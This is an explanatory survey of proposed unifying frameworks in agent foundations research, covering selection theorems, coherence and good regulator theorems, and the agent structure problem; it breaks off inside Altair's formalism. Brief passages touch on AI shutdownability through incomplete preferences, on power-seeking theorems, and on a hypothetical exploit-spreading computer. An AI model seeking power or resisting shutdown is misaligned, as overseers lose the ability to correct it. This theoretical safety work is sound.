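# Proposed unifying frameworks for the theory of agents in AI alignment research

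## What a common theory of agents would have to do

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how ideal or real ones reason. Researchers pursue it to support AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act on goals that are good for people. They found most of its results separately, using different definitions and mathematics. Several researchers have since proposed a method, problem, research program, principle or notation as a unifying framework for those results. The main candidates are selection theorems, the agent structure problem, the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), geometric rationality and causal influence diagrams (CIDs).

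In the loosest sense, an agent is something that does things on purpose. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who originated the LTA, describes an intelligent agent as one that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans that lead to particular goals. Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, lists five parts on its page *Agent*: a boundary with the environment, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and some mechanism, such as planning or search, that picks actions using the values and the model. A chess program arguably has all five. A thermostat has a boundary, a sensor, a switch and perhaps a goal, but it doesn't predict tomorrow's temperature or compare plans. Neither Kosoy's description nor Dovetail's is precise enough to prove theorems about, and *Decomposing Agency* notes that agency has no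 commonly accepted formal definition.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave an early argument for why alignment researchers would want a common theory of agents. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the older work. They argued that engineers need a precise account of the problem a system is meant to solve before they can trust it outside its tests, because a capable search process can find solutions that no tester imagined. In their example, a genetic algorithm whose task was to make an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Claude Shannon gave computer chess such an account in 1950, when he described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can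 build the full tree, but it explains what a practical chess heuristic approximates.

Kosoy adds that a proof of alignment would move the doubt from the whole design to the proof's assumptions, much as in cryptography, where a secure protocol still fails if someone picks a birthday as the password. Altair's group, Dovetail, expects less. In *How theory can help AI safety*, it looks for qualitative results, similar to the theorems programmers use to rule out kinds of algorithm that would be too slow. In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the field's research culture, the essayist calls AI safety fundamentally an engineering problem and would prefer narrower theoretical work that clears up particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

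### The basic concepts

A **policy** is a rule that maps everything a system has observed so far to its next action. The system need not be an agent. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair gives the example of "stay against the left wall", a rule that solves any maze without loops but is uninteresting in terms of agency. The **environment** takes in the system's actions and returns observations, and often a numerical reward.

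In a **Markov decision process** (MDP), the most studied kind of environment, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. Kosoy uses a password game as an example. Suppose the password has four binary digits. The state is the string typed so far, and each action adds a 0 or a 1. A wrong password returns the player to the empty string, and the right one leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 for every step the player stays there. All other states give no reward.

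**Regret** is how much worse a policy performs than the best policy for the same environment. The best policy for the password game already contains the right digits and reaches the rewarded state in four steps. A policy that tries the sixteen passwords one after another needs 8.5 attempts on average, or 34 steps, so its average regret is 30. With twenty digits, the average search takes about ten million steps, although the password can be written in twenty bits. An environment with a short description can therefore still take a long time to learn.

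Learning is impossible in some environments. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a high-reward state and action B to a low-reward state; in the other, the two are swapped. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step and a policy chooses A with probability *p*, its average loss per step is 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second, so it loses at least a half per step in one of them. Later experience can't help, because the first transition is irreversible. Kosoy calls such transitions traps, and they rule out any useful bound on regret that covers both environments.

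**Expected utility** is the average of a numerical measure of how good an action's possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. If a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a soaking is worth 0 and the chance of rain is 30%, then leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7. If a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 whether or not it rains, carrying it is better.

The **VNM axioms**, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, are four conditions on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities:

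- completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent;
- transitivity: whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z;
- continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Under the independence axiom, for instance, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. The axioms hold exactly when the preferences maximise expected utility for some utility function. Kosoy treats this theorem as some evidence for expected utility, but gives more weight to the large body of control theory, game theory and learning theory that researchers have built on expected utility.

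A **world model** is information inside a system that can be used to predict how its environment works. A robot that maps the maze as it goes and plans its route on the map has a world model, while the wall-following rule does not. Dovetail argues informally that any system that succeeds across many environments needs one, because the actions that help in one environment make things worse in another, and the system must therefore use its observations to work out which environment it is in. Altair also describes a difficult case, a giant table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. The table could match a good agent's behaviour for any fixed length of time without planning, but it would be enormous. With two possible observations per step, the thirtieth step alone needs more than a billion rows.

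AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, combines most of these concepts. It considers every computable environment, each written as a program, and gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced a different one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights, assuming it will keep choosing this way. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer can run it. Traps also rule out a general regret bound for AIXI, because both of Kosoy's environments are computable, so AIXI has to consider both.

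### Many partial theories and no agreed paradigm

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why this is a problem. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, he acts only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

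Even a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten can go wrong for Emmy, an embedded agent. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, she gives taking the five a probability of zero. The standard formula for computing what would follow if she took the five then divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant sort such difficulties into four groups: how an embedded agent chooses, how it models a world larger than itself, how it builds successors that it can trust, and how it keeps its own parts from working against it. They insist that these are aspects of one problem.

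The solutions, however, came one at a time. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists nine strands of work in the MIRI tradition. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Functional decision theory deals with choices where copies or predictors of the agent are present. Reflective oracles let agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, and Cartesian frames describe the boundary between an agent and its world. Each has its own definitions, and a theorem in one does not usually carry over to another. The common name, "Agent Foundations", also came fairly late. According to a 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the name was added to the agenda's title to help distinguish it from a second agenda. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent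 Foundations team because MIRI's senior figures no longer expected significant results in time.

Researchers often call a field in this state **preparadigmatic**, a term from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains it as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Altair's *About this wiki* makes the stronger claim that there are very few statements about agent foundations that most of its researchers would accept without modification.

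Not everyone accepts the label. *We are confused about agency* points to economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory, which already share powerful concepts such as probability. It compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and many separate mechanisms. One commenter replied that the field does have a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, and that its anomalies are clues to a better one. The underlying disagreement is about whether a clean theory of bounded agents, those with limited computing power, exists. Another commenter argued that such a theory should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the limits are lifted. The essayist answered, correctly, that this is a condition the theory would have to meet if it exists, not evidence that it does. A unifying framework may therefore not exist, and only results can settle the matter.

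### Five different kinds of unifier

The five candidates are different sorts of thing, which makes it hard to compare them directly.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposes a method for studying agents, which is to ask what sort of agent a selection pressure, such as evolution or machine-learning training, favours in a broad class of environments. Wentworth expects the answers to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps only one, but thinks the method is useful even if they don't. The agent structure problem is the single question of whether behaving like an agent implies being built like one, and a proof either way would count as progress. The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a full research program, with a list of problems that starts from AIXI's defects and is meant to lead to a general mathematical theory. Geometric rationality is a principle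 that gives averages formed by multiplication a role that standard theory reserves for averages formed by addition. Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) are a language for drawing decisions, chance events and utilities in one causal graph.

A researcher could use all five frameworks at once, because a method and a language do not compete. The frameworks already overlap. Kosoy cites selection theorems as related to one of the LTA's problems, how agents can form by accident. Altair introduces the agent structure problem as a hypothetical selection theorem. Wentworth's examples of existing selection theorems include the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The Kelly criterion is also the textbook example of using a geometric average.

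The proposed frameworks conflict on some points. Wentworth thinks utility functions are not quite the right way to represent goals, while Kosoy classifies the reliance on expected utility as a "nonproblem". Anyone who wants a single theory of agents will have to choose between these views.

### Two tests

The first test of a unifying framework is whether it yields results that its parts did not, since it could otherwise just give old results a new name. Computing has a clear success of this kind. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the nature of the field, observes that once researchers had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without going back to check it against reality. Alan Turing showed that one machine, given the right input, can do any calculation that another computer can, a fact about all computers that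 nobody could have learned by studying just one.

A framework can also merely rename existing results. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors mentioned a paper, written with three colleagues, on what learning algorithms do when rewards depend on both the action taken and the probabilities with which they act. Linsefors thought it counted as a selection theorem, and Wentworth agreed. They may be right, but the four had proved their results without the label, so the paper is evidence that the category is broad, but not that it helps anyone prove things.

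The other test is **uptake**, which means that researchers other than a framework's originator use its definitions or results in their own work. Altair argues in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that if you can't eventually convince other people that your understanding of a concept is valid, then perhaps you are still wrong, even if you no longer feel confused. Agreement matters more than usual in a preparadigmatic field because it is part of the goal. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes the task as finding definitions that become generally agreed to capture the relevant properties of AI systems, and a definition that only its inventor uses has not met that goal.

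Some kinds of uptake count for more than others. The weakest is commentary, meaning reviews, summaries and passing citations. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong called selection theorems the most promising paradigm of their kind, but doubted that "agent" was the right category for systems such as large language models. Work by people whom the framework's originator trained or paid counts for more, because they had to use the definitions and might have found them useless. But they also had a reason to start that has little to do with the framework's merits. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* records that Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on that problem, and any work the bounty brought in belongs in this middle category.

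The strongest grade is independent work, in which someone outside the originator's circle takes up the question and proves something new. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret must have a world model and a memory that resembles beliefs. The paper, presented at a mainstream conference on uncertainty in AI, also has the phrase "selection theorems" in its subtitle, but borrowing the phrase without proving anything new would count only as commentary.

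Both tests are needed because they can give different results. A notation may spread because it is convenient, without leading to any new theorems, and a theory that only one or two people use may produce new theorems for years. Uptake also depends on money, fashion and how hard the mathematics is to learn, so low uptake is weaker evidence against a framework than high uptake is in its favour.

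## Selection theorems as a general method

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth starts from theorists' disagreement about what kind of thing a goal is. Most write a goal as a utility function, but they give the function different inputs. Theorems about betting apply it to the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often apply it to states of the world or to whole sequences of states. Wentworth thinks human goals concern variables in a person's own model of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which nobody can determine directly from the positions of atoms.

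Wentworth borrows a term from programming for what is missing. A function's type signature gives the kind of data that goes in and the kind that comes out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same type signature, because both turn a number into a number. The type signature of an agent is the answer to three questions:

- Representation: what are the agent's main parts, and what mathematical objects describe them? A goal might be one utility function, several, or something else.
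- Interfaces: what does each part take in, and what does it pass to the other parts and to the environment?
- Embedding: how do these abstract parts correspond to the physical system, such as a brain or a chip?

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction for newcomers, uses two floor-mopping robots as an example. Robot A wants to polish an unpolished floor and to remove the polish from a polished one, so it gets stuck applying and removing polish. It also treats its camera image as the state of the room, so if someone holds a photograph of another room up to the camera, it behaves as if it were in that room. Robot B polishes the floor and moves on, and when something blocks its view, it tries to look around the obstacle. Someone who keeps the better robot at each round of prototyping will end up with robots built like B, perhaps without ever thinking about how a robot should represent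 a room. Wentworth corrected one detail in a comment, saying that both robots' goals may depend on the state of the room, but only B turns that state into a number and acts to increase it.

The environment matters as much as the robot. In the video game Pac-Man, the screen shows everything a player needs to know, so it would do no harm for A to treat images as reality.

### The form of a selection theorem

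A selection theorem needs a selection pressure and a class of environments. The theorist assumes some parts of the type signature, often implicitly, and derives others. Wentworth's definition doesn't require the theorem to describe the process of selection. The theorem can state a property of the best designs, or of most good designs, with a separate argument needed to show that selection will find them. It also doesn't have to answer all three questions about the agent, because Wentworth hopes to combine many narrow theorems.

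Some of the suggested starting points are observations that nobody has yet turned into mathematics, such as the fact that animals that stay fixed in one place don't usually evolve brains. Wentworth also recommends applying an existing theorem to a real system, seeing where it fails and repairing it. The two best-developed examples of selection theorems, the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem, have both been revised in this way.

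### From a money pump to expected utility

Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay one cent to swap a slice for a preferred one. The diner starts with a mushroom slice and $5.00. A trader offers pineapple for the mushroom slice, then onion for the pineapple, then mushroom for the onion. After these three swaps, the diner has a mushroom slice again and $4.97. After a hundred rounds of the same three swaps, the diner has $2.00. If the diner had refused every trade, they would have the same slice and the full $5.00.

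This is a **money pump**. Any consistent ranking of the toppings prevents it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that there are at least six such rankings and that the argument does not favour any of them. A ranking can be written as numbers, such as 3 for onion, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom, and these numbers are a simple utility function.

A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. The diner will then pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells the diner both tickets for $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so the diner is certain to lose 20 cents. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the diner instead. Only probabilities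 that add up to one avoid a certain loss. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a **Dutch book**.

The **coherence theorems** generalise such arguments. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Elliott Thornley, a critic of how alignment researchers use these results, states the complete class theorem in *There are no coherence theorems*. The theorem holds that a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability.

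In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth restates the result as a type signature. The representation consists of a utility function and a probability distribution. The agent takes in observations, uses them to update the distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and outputs actions. The embedding rests on the assumption that the agent interacts with its environment only through well-defined bets. The Kelly criterion fits the same pattern, with the logarithm of wealth as the utility.

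The diner's story depends on two further assumptions. There has to be a resource, like money, that the agent does not value for itself, and the agent must not enjoy trading, since otherwise the three swaps might be worth three cents. *Understanding Selection Theorems* argues that such resources are not part of the basic physics of the world. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful label for what evolution favours, but it is not a physical quantity. A better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Wentworth suggests that Turner's theorems, in which the best strategies for most goals involve gaining power, could supply a substitute for money.

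The theorems also typically assume that the agent has no internal state, meaning nothing inside it that changes as it trades and affects which trades it will accept next.

### When the agent has internal state

Financial markets don't in general behave like a single maximiser of expected utility, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. The theorems would lead us to expect otherwise, because markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can pump for money, and they trade in exactly the kind of bets that the theorems require. Wentworth attributes this to a market's internal state. Each trade changes how wealth is divided among the traders, which affects later trades, but the market can't bet on that division.

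When a system has internal state, the conclusion changes from maximising one utility function to **Pareto optimality** over several, where no available change would raise one utility without lowering another. Such a system behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. Wentworth had proved this only for choices without probabilities, and conjectured that it also holds for choices with them.

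Wentworth later withdrew the conclusion. *Why Not Subagents?* describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. They give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes moves from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave both better off. Before trading starts, they can sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If this shifts ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains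 0.1 in expected utility.

Contracts like this remain worth signing until the committee's preferences amount to a single utility function. The argument is informal, as the post acknowledges. It assumes that John and David expect the same trades, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. *Why Not Subagents?* also reasonably asks economists who think real markets have no representative agent why nobody has become rich by arranging the missing contracts.

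*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* frames the disagreement in terms of selection. One speaker argues that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no equally compelling reason for it to remove path-dependent preferences. The other replies that systems with such preferences are also at a disadvantage, because they pass up gains. Both can be right, since missed gains create weaker selection pressure than steady losses. Whether selection favours a committee or a single maximiser depends on whether a system's parts can make binding agreements, a question the original theorems do not cover.

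### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Coherence theorems are mostly about goals. The best-known result about world models comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), who set out to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They thought this would give brain science a theoretical basis, because a brain that keeps its owner alive would have to model its surroundings.

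In their set-up, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied.

For example, a thermostat might keep a house at 20 degrees by heating it on cold days, cooling it on hot days and doing nothing on mild days. The entropy of the indoor temperature is then zero. If the three kinds of day are equally common and the thermostat instead heats the house to 25 degrees on half of the mild days, one day in six is too warm and the entropy rises to about 0.65 bits.

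The general proof follows the same idea. Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could always produce whichever of the two is more common overall, which would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator uses just one of them. It therefore assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

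That is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth notes that a regulator that just copies its input to its output would qualify, however complicated the system. Even a regulator that always does the same thing would qualify if that kept the outcome constant, since it still assigns an action to each state. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer anything.

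Conant and Ashby were more careful in the text than in the title. They admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as needlessly complex. They also remarked that "model" has so many definitions that one might seem able to prove almost anything by adjusting them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which treats the regulator and its world as computer programs, notes that critics have objected to the loose definitions and to a proof that does not clearly establish the main claim.

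Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. The regulator now gets an observation *X* instead of the state, and its task is to maximise expected utility. If two observations lead to the same probabilities for *S*, the same action is optimal for both, so the simplest optimal regulator acts as if it worked out those probabilities and chose its action from them alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this kind of result to cases where the outcome is partly random even when the state and the action are fixed.

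The larger change gives the regulator a memory. The regulator sees *X*, stores information about it in *M*, and later receives a second input, *Y*, which determines its task. It must then act using only *M* and *Y*.

Suppose *X* is this morning's weather reading. If the regulator's only later task is to decide whether to take an umbrella, it needs to store only a yes or a no. But suppose it may be offered, at any price, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. At 75 cents, it should buy the ticket if the reading makes rain 80% likely but not if the reading makes rain 70% likely, so its memory has to distinguish the two. If dark clouds and a falling barometer each make rain 70% likely, they never require different decisions, and remembering which occurred would waste space. The smallest memory that always allows the best decision therefore encodes exactly the probabilities of *S* given *X*.

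Wentworth calls the result the Gooder Regulator Theorem and gives four conditions for it:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
- information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward;
- storing information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can;
- the later tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities matters for at least one of them.

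The last condition is plausible for a system that has to handle many different tasks. Exact optimality and the smallest possible memory are much less realistic, and a trained neural network is unlikely to have either. The theorem also doesn't cover how a regulator uses its model or what its goals are.

### Why behaviour says little about structure

The repaired theorem is **structural** because it describes what a part of the system must contain. The coherence theorems, by contrast, are **behavioural**. They concern which actions a system takes, and a system satisfies them by acting as if it had a utility function.

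A behavioural theorem reveals little about internals because very different mechanisms can produce the same actions, as Altair's giant table shows. No sequence of bets within the table's length could distinguish it from the agent it matches, so a theorem stated only in terms of bets applies equally to both. Wentworth reaches a conclusion about internal structure by adding a premise about it, a penalty on memory use. His theorem also assumes that the regulator has a separate memory, and then justifies calling that memory a model.

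The difference matters for predictions. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but will probably settle the argument at some point and drive off.

Nayebi has since derived internal structure from performance. The agent structure problem asks for more: the whole arrangement of an agent's parts.

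### From what selection favours to what people build

Wentworth expects sufficiently good selection theorems to go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment. They could show what form human values take, since evolution selected humans, and what kinds of agent might form inside a trained system. For AI systems, the argument is that designs without a certain property perform worse than designs with it, and that training finds the better designs, so the systems people build will have the property. This argument is useful for safety only if the property matters.

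Thornley disputes that designs without the property lose. The VNM theorem and its relatives are not about dominated strategies. Dutch books constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, and completeness is the VNM axiom Thornley doubts most.

Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would take the egg with the extra dollar. A person with a preferential gap could fall into a money pump, trading the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and ending up a dollar poorer. Their preferences don't force them to make the second trade, so they can avoid the loss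 by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader replied that the title is wrong, and that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing Dutch books. The contract between John and David is a more specific reply. Thornley's policy keeps an agent from ending up with something worse than an option it turned down, but the agent can still miss gains that a contract would secure. Thornley is right that the cited theorems do not establish completeness, and the contract argument is too informal to count as the missing theorem.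 The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that people can shut down, and *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that this won't work unless someone finds a way around the contract argument.

Training may not find a better design even if one exists. Wentworth therefore explicitly requires that the range of possible strategies be rich enough and that the selection process be able to reach the better ones. Human evolution suggests that selection can fail to do this, since, as Grace notes, people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years. But Grace adds that well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer, so the human record is a poor guide to AI systems.

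The theorem must also apply to the kind of system that training produces. The reviewer who doubted that "agent" fits large language models would replace the word with "artifact", meaning anything an optimisation process produces. Examples include a human brain and the decimal 1.41421356237, an approximation to the square root of 2 produced by Newton's method. Some theorems would then derive what a given process produces, while others would work out what kind of process leads to a given product.

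Wentworth's list of questions partly answers this objection, because it includes whether the system has well-defined goals or a world model at all. But the objection does apply to the coherence theorems, which assume a system that chooses among bets. The wider category also has a drawback, because we would probably learn little about either brains or square roots from a theorem that covered both.

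Rohin Shah made the best-known objection to the idea that the property matters for safety. Grace reconstructs it with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else, then the creature maximises expected utility perfectly. A utility function like this exists for any behaviour, so maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

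Grace accepts the logic but replies that the question is what coherence makes likely. In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to add morning classes for $7, and then accepts evening-only access for a $1 discount, so it now pays $6. An observer could invent a utility function that fits this sequence. But if the program really contains preferences for more access and for more money, and weighs them inconsistently, both the program and the people who built it have a reason to change it. Competitors that waste less will also do better. Grace thinks such changes usually lead to a more consistent pursuit of similar goals, and only rarely to anything like the twitching creature.

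This reply depends on what is inside the system, which the coherence theorems do not specify. A program that tends to act in certain ways but contains nothing like a preference may have no inconsistency to correct. Shah's objection therefore still applies to any attempt to derive goal-directed AI from the theorems alone, while Grace gives a reason to expect some pressure toward goal-directedness. Grace does not claim to know how strong that pressure is, and does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

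## The agent structure problem

The agent structure problem is the question of when a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of an agent.

Dovetail's page *Behavior versus structure* explains why it matters for safety whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. A system that acts like an agent in some situations may not do so in others, but a system built like an agent will. If behaviour does imply structure, Dovetail argues, developers could use a trained model's performance, which they already measure, to put a lower limit on how much of an agent it is. If it doesn't, some systems could perform well across many environments without being agents, and those might be safer to build.

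### From Garrabrant's question to Wentworth's problem

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was both true and useful, but thought that trying would help to clarify them. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would be an easy way to cheat. Garrabrant also allowed the architecture to lie outside the system. For example, a giant table of actions does no planning, but perhaps only an agent could have compiled it.

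Wentworth gave a narrower version in September 2022, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. It starts with a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. For example, someone who commissions a house abroad brings distant bricks into one of the very few arrangements that make up a house. The aim is to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or the optimisation stronger.

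Thomas Kwa had already offered $5,000 to anyone who stated such a theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did. He would also have paid for a disproof that came with a proof of a weaker statement. Dovetail credits the bounty to Wentworth, but Wentworth quotes it in his post as Kwa's offer.

Wentworth's search process takes in any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. It doesn't have to try out actions one by one. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Both must be modules, exchanging information with the rest of the system only through defined inputs and outputs. A car's navigation device works roughly this way, since the route finder accepts any destination and would still work if someone replaced the map. Random interference, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a brain's world model, doesn't violate this condition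 because it brings no useful information.

Wentworth gives no credit for results about behaviour alone, which excludes the standard coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem. A theorem about Markov decision processes wouldn't count either, because nothing in them is hidden from the agent. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof must show that nothing like the claim holds in any such framework. Wentworth's model for a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved it for one system of arithmetic, but the proof carries over to any other system that is expressive enough.

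### Alex Flint's objections

In the comments, Alex Flint described an agent that would steer the world without keeping a world model. Suppose it must decide when to leave for the airport and starts with a plan to leave at noon. In each round it imagines several possible states of the traffic and scores each by how well it fits the evidence. It then shifts the departure time slightly in the direction that would help, giving more weight to the states that fit better. After many rounds it should settle on the same time as an agent that first modelled the traffic and then planned. But it never stores an overall model of the traffic, and someone reading its machine code would struggle to separate the modelling from the planning.

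This objection is a serious problem for Wentworth's requirement of separate modules. It is less serious for the looser idea that a successful agent must model the world, because each imagined state of the traffic is a small, temporary world model. Flint concedes that the tangled agent generally needs more computation, and says it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. Wentworth did not reply to this objection.

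Flint also listed things that seem to control distant parts of the world without modelling them:

- a nuclear bomb;
- a pathogen that sets a whole population coughing;
- a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a stored security exploit to take over other machines;
- an animal species that spreads and changes the places it colonises.

Eigil Rischel replied that the first example, the bomb, doesn't satisfy the premise, because it leaves things in disorder and disordered states make up a large share of the possible states. Adam Jermyn argued that the pathogen and the exploit are not robust, because immune systems adapt and programmers patch their software, whereas an agent with a world model could look for another exploit. Kwa's wording had left out robustness, and Wentworth added it after Thane Ruthenis pointed out that it was needed. Ruthenis's example of robust control was a thermostat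 that could hold a room's temperature even if a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

Rischel's second argument against the exploit was that almost no initial state of a computer contains one, so the programmer, who does have a world model, should count as part of the system. Flint replied that almost no initial state of a lump of atoms contains a programmer either, and that an exploit is much simpler than a person. Flint is right about that, but Jermyn's point about robustness still deals with the exploit.

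The colonising species is the hardest of the four, because natural selection does adapt the species to the conditions it meets. Jermyn suggested that DNA adapted to its surroundings is a kind of world model and mating a very short-sighted kind of planning, but suspected that these might be the wrong concepts. Flint then proposed a computer that builds simple robots and each day makes more of whichever kind collected the most resources the day before. This computer has no obvious model or plan. Its designers could train it to predict how each robot design would perform and let it search those predictions. It would then clearly have both a world model and a search process, but only because its designers wanted faster progress. Flint suspects that a world model with search is just one of several ways to organise information for action.

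Wentworth accepted that a single counterexample could in principle refute the claim, but would not be surprised if it showed only that the problem statement lacked a condition. That is reasonable while the wording is unsettled, but it also means that no example can refute the claim until someone specifies the conditions.

### Altair's formalism

Altair tried to fix them in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which came out of a part-time project with a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. For Altair, something shows agent-like behaviour if it makes events around it take a different course from the one they would take by default. The more specific the target it hits, the more agent-like the behaviour. Agent-like structure has three parts:

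- a world model, which starts out ignorant and updates on observations;
- a planning module, which finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes;
- a representation of values, which selects the preferred outcome.

An exact expected utility maximiser would fit this description, but Altair wants to include a much larger class of imperfect systems that still perform well.

The formalism couples a policy to an environment. The environment has a state *s* and the policy has a memory *m*. In Altair's simplest version, every observation and every action is a single bit. Each time step then has four parts:

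1. The environment produces an observation, *o* = obs(*s*).
2. The policy updates its memory, *m*′ = Φ_π(*m*, *o*).
3. The policy chooses an action, *a* = act(*m*′).
4. The environment moves to a new state, *s*′ = Φ_env(*s*, *a*).

For example, a room at 17 degrees might produce a 1, meaning "cold". The policy stores the 1 and outputs a 1, meaning "heat", and the room warms to 18 degrees. The policy receives only the bit, but its performance depends on the actual temperature. Like AIXI, the policy is separate from its environment. Altair leaves embedded agents for later work.

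Next come a class of environments, ENV, and a class of policies, POL. All the environments share one set of possible states, so that results in them are comparable. Every policy runs in every environment, and perf(π, *t*) is a single number for how well policy π has done overall by time *t*. Altair then keeps only the policies that perform well enough and have a short enough description:

POL(*t*, *r*, *n*) = {π : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *n*}

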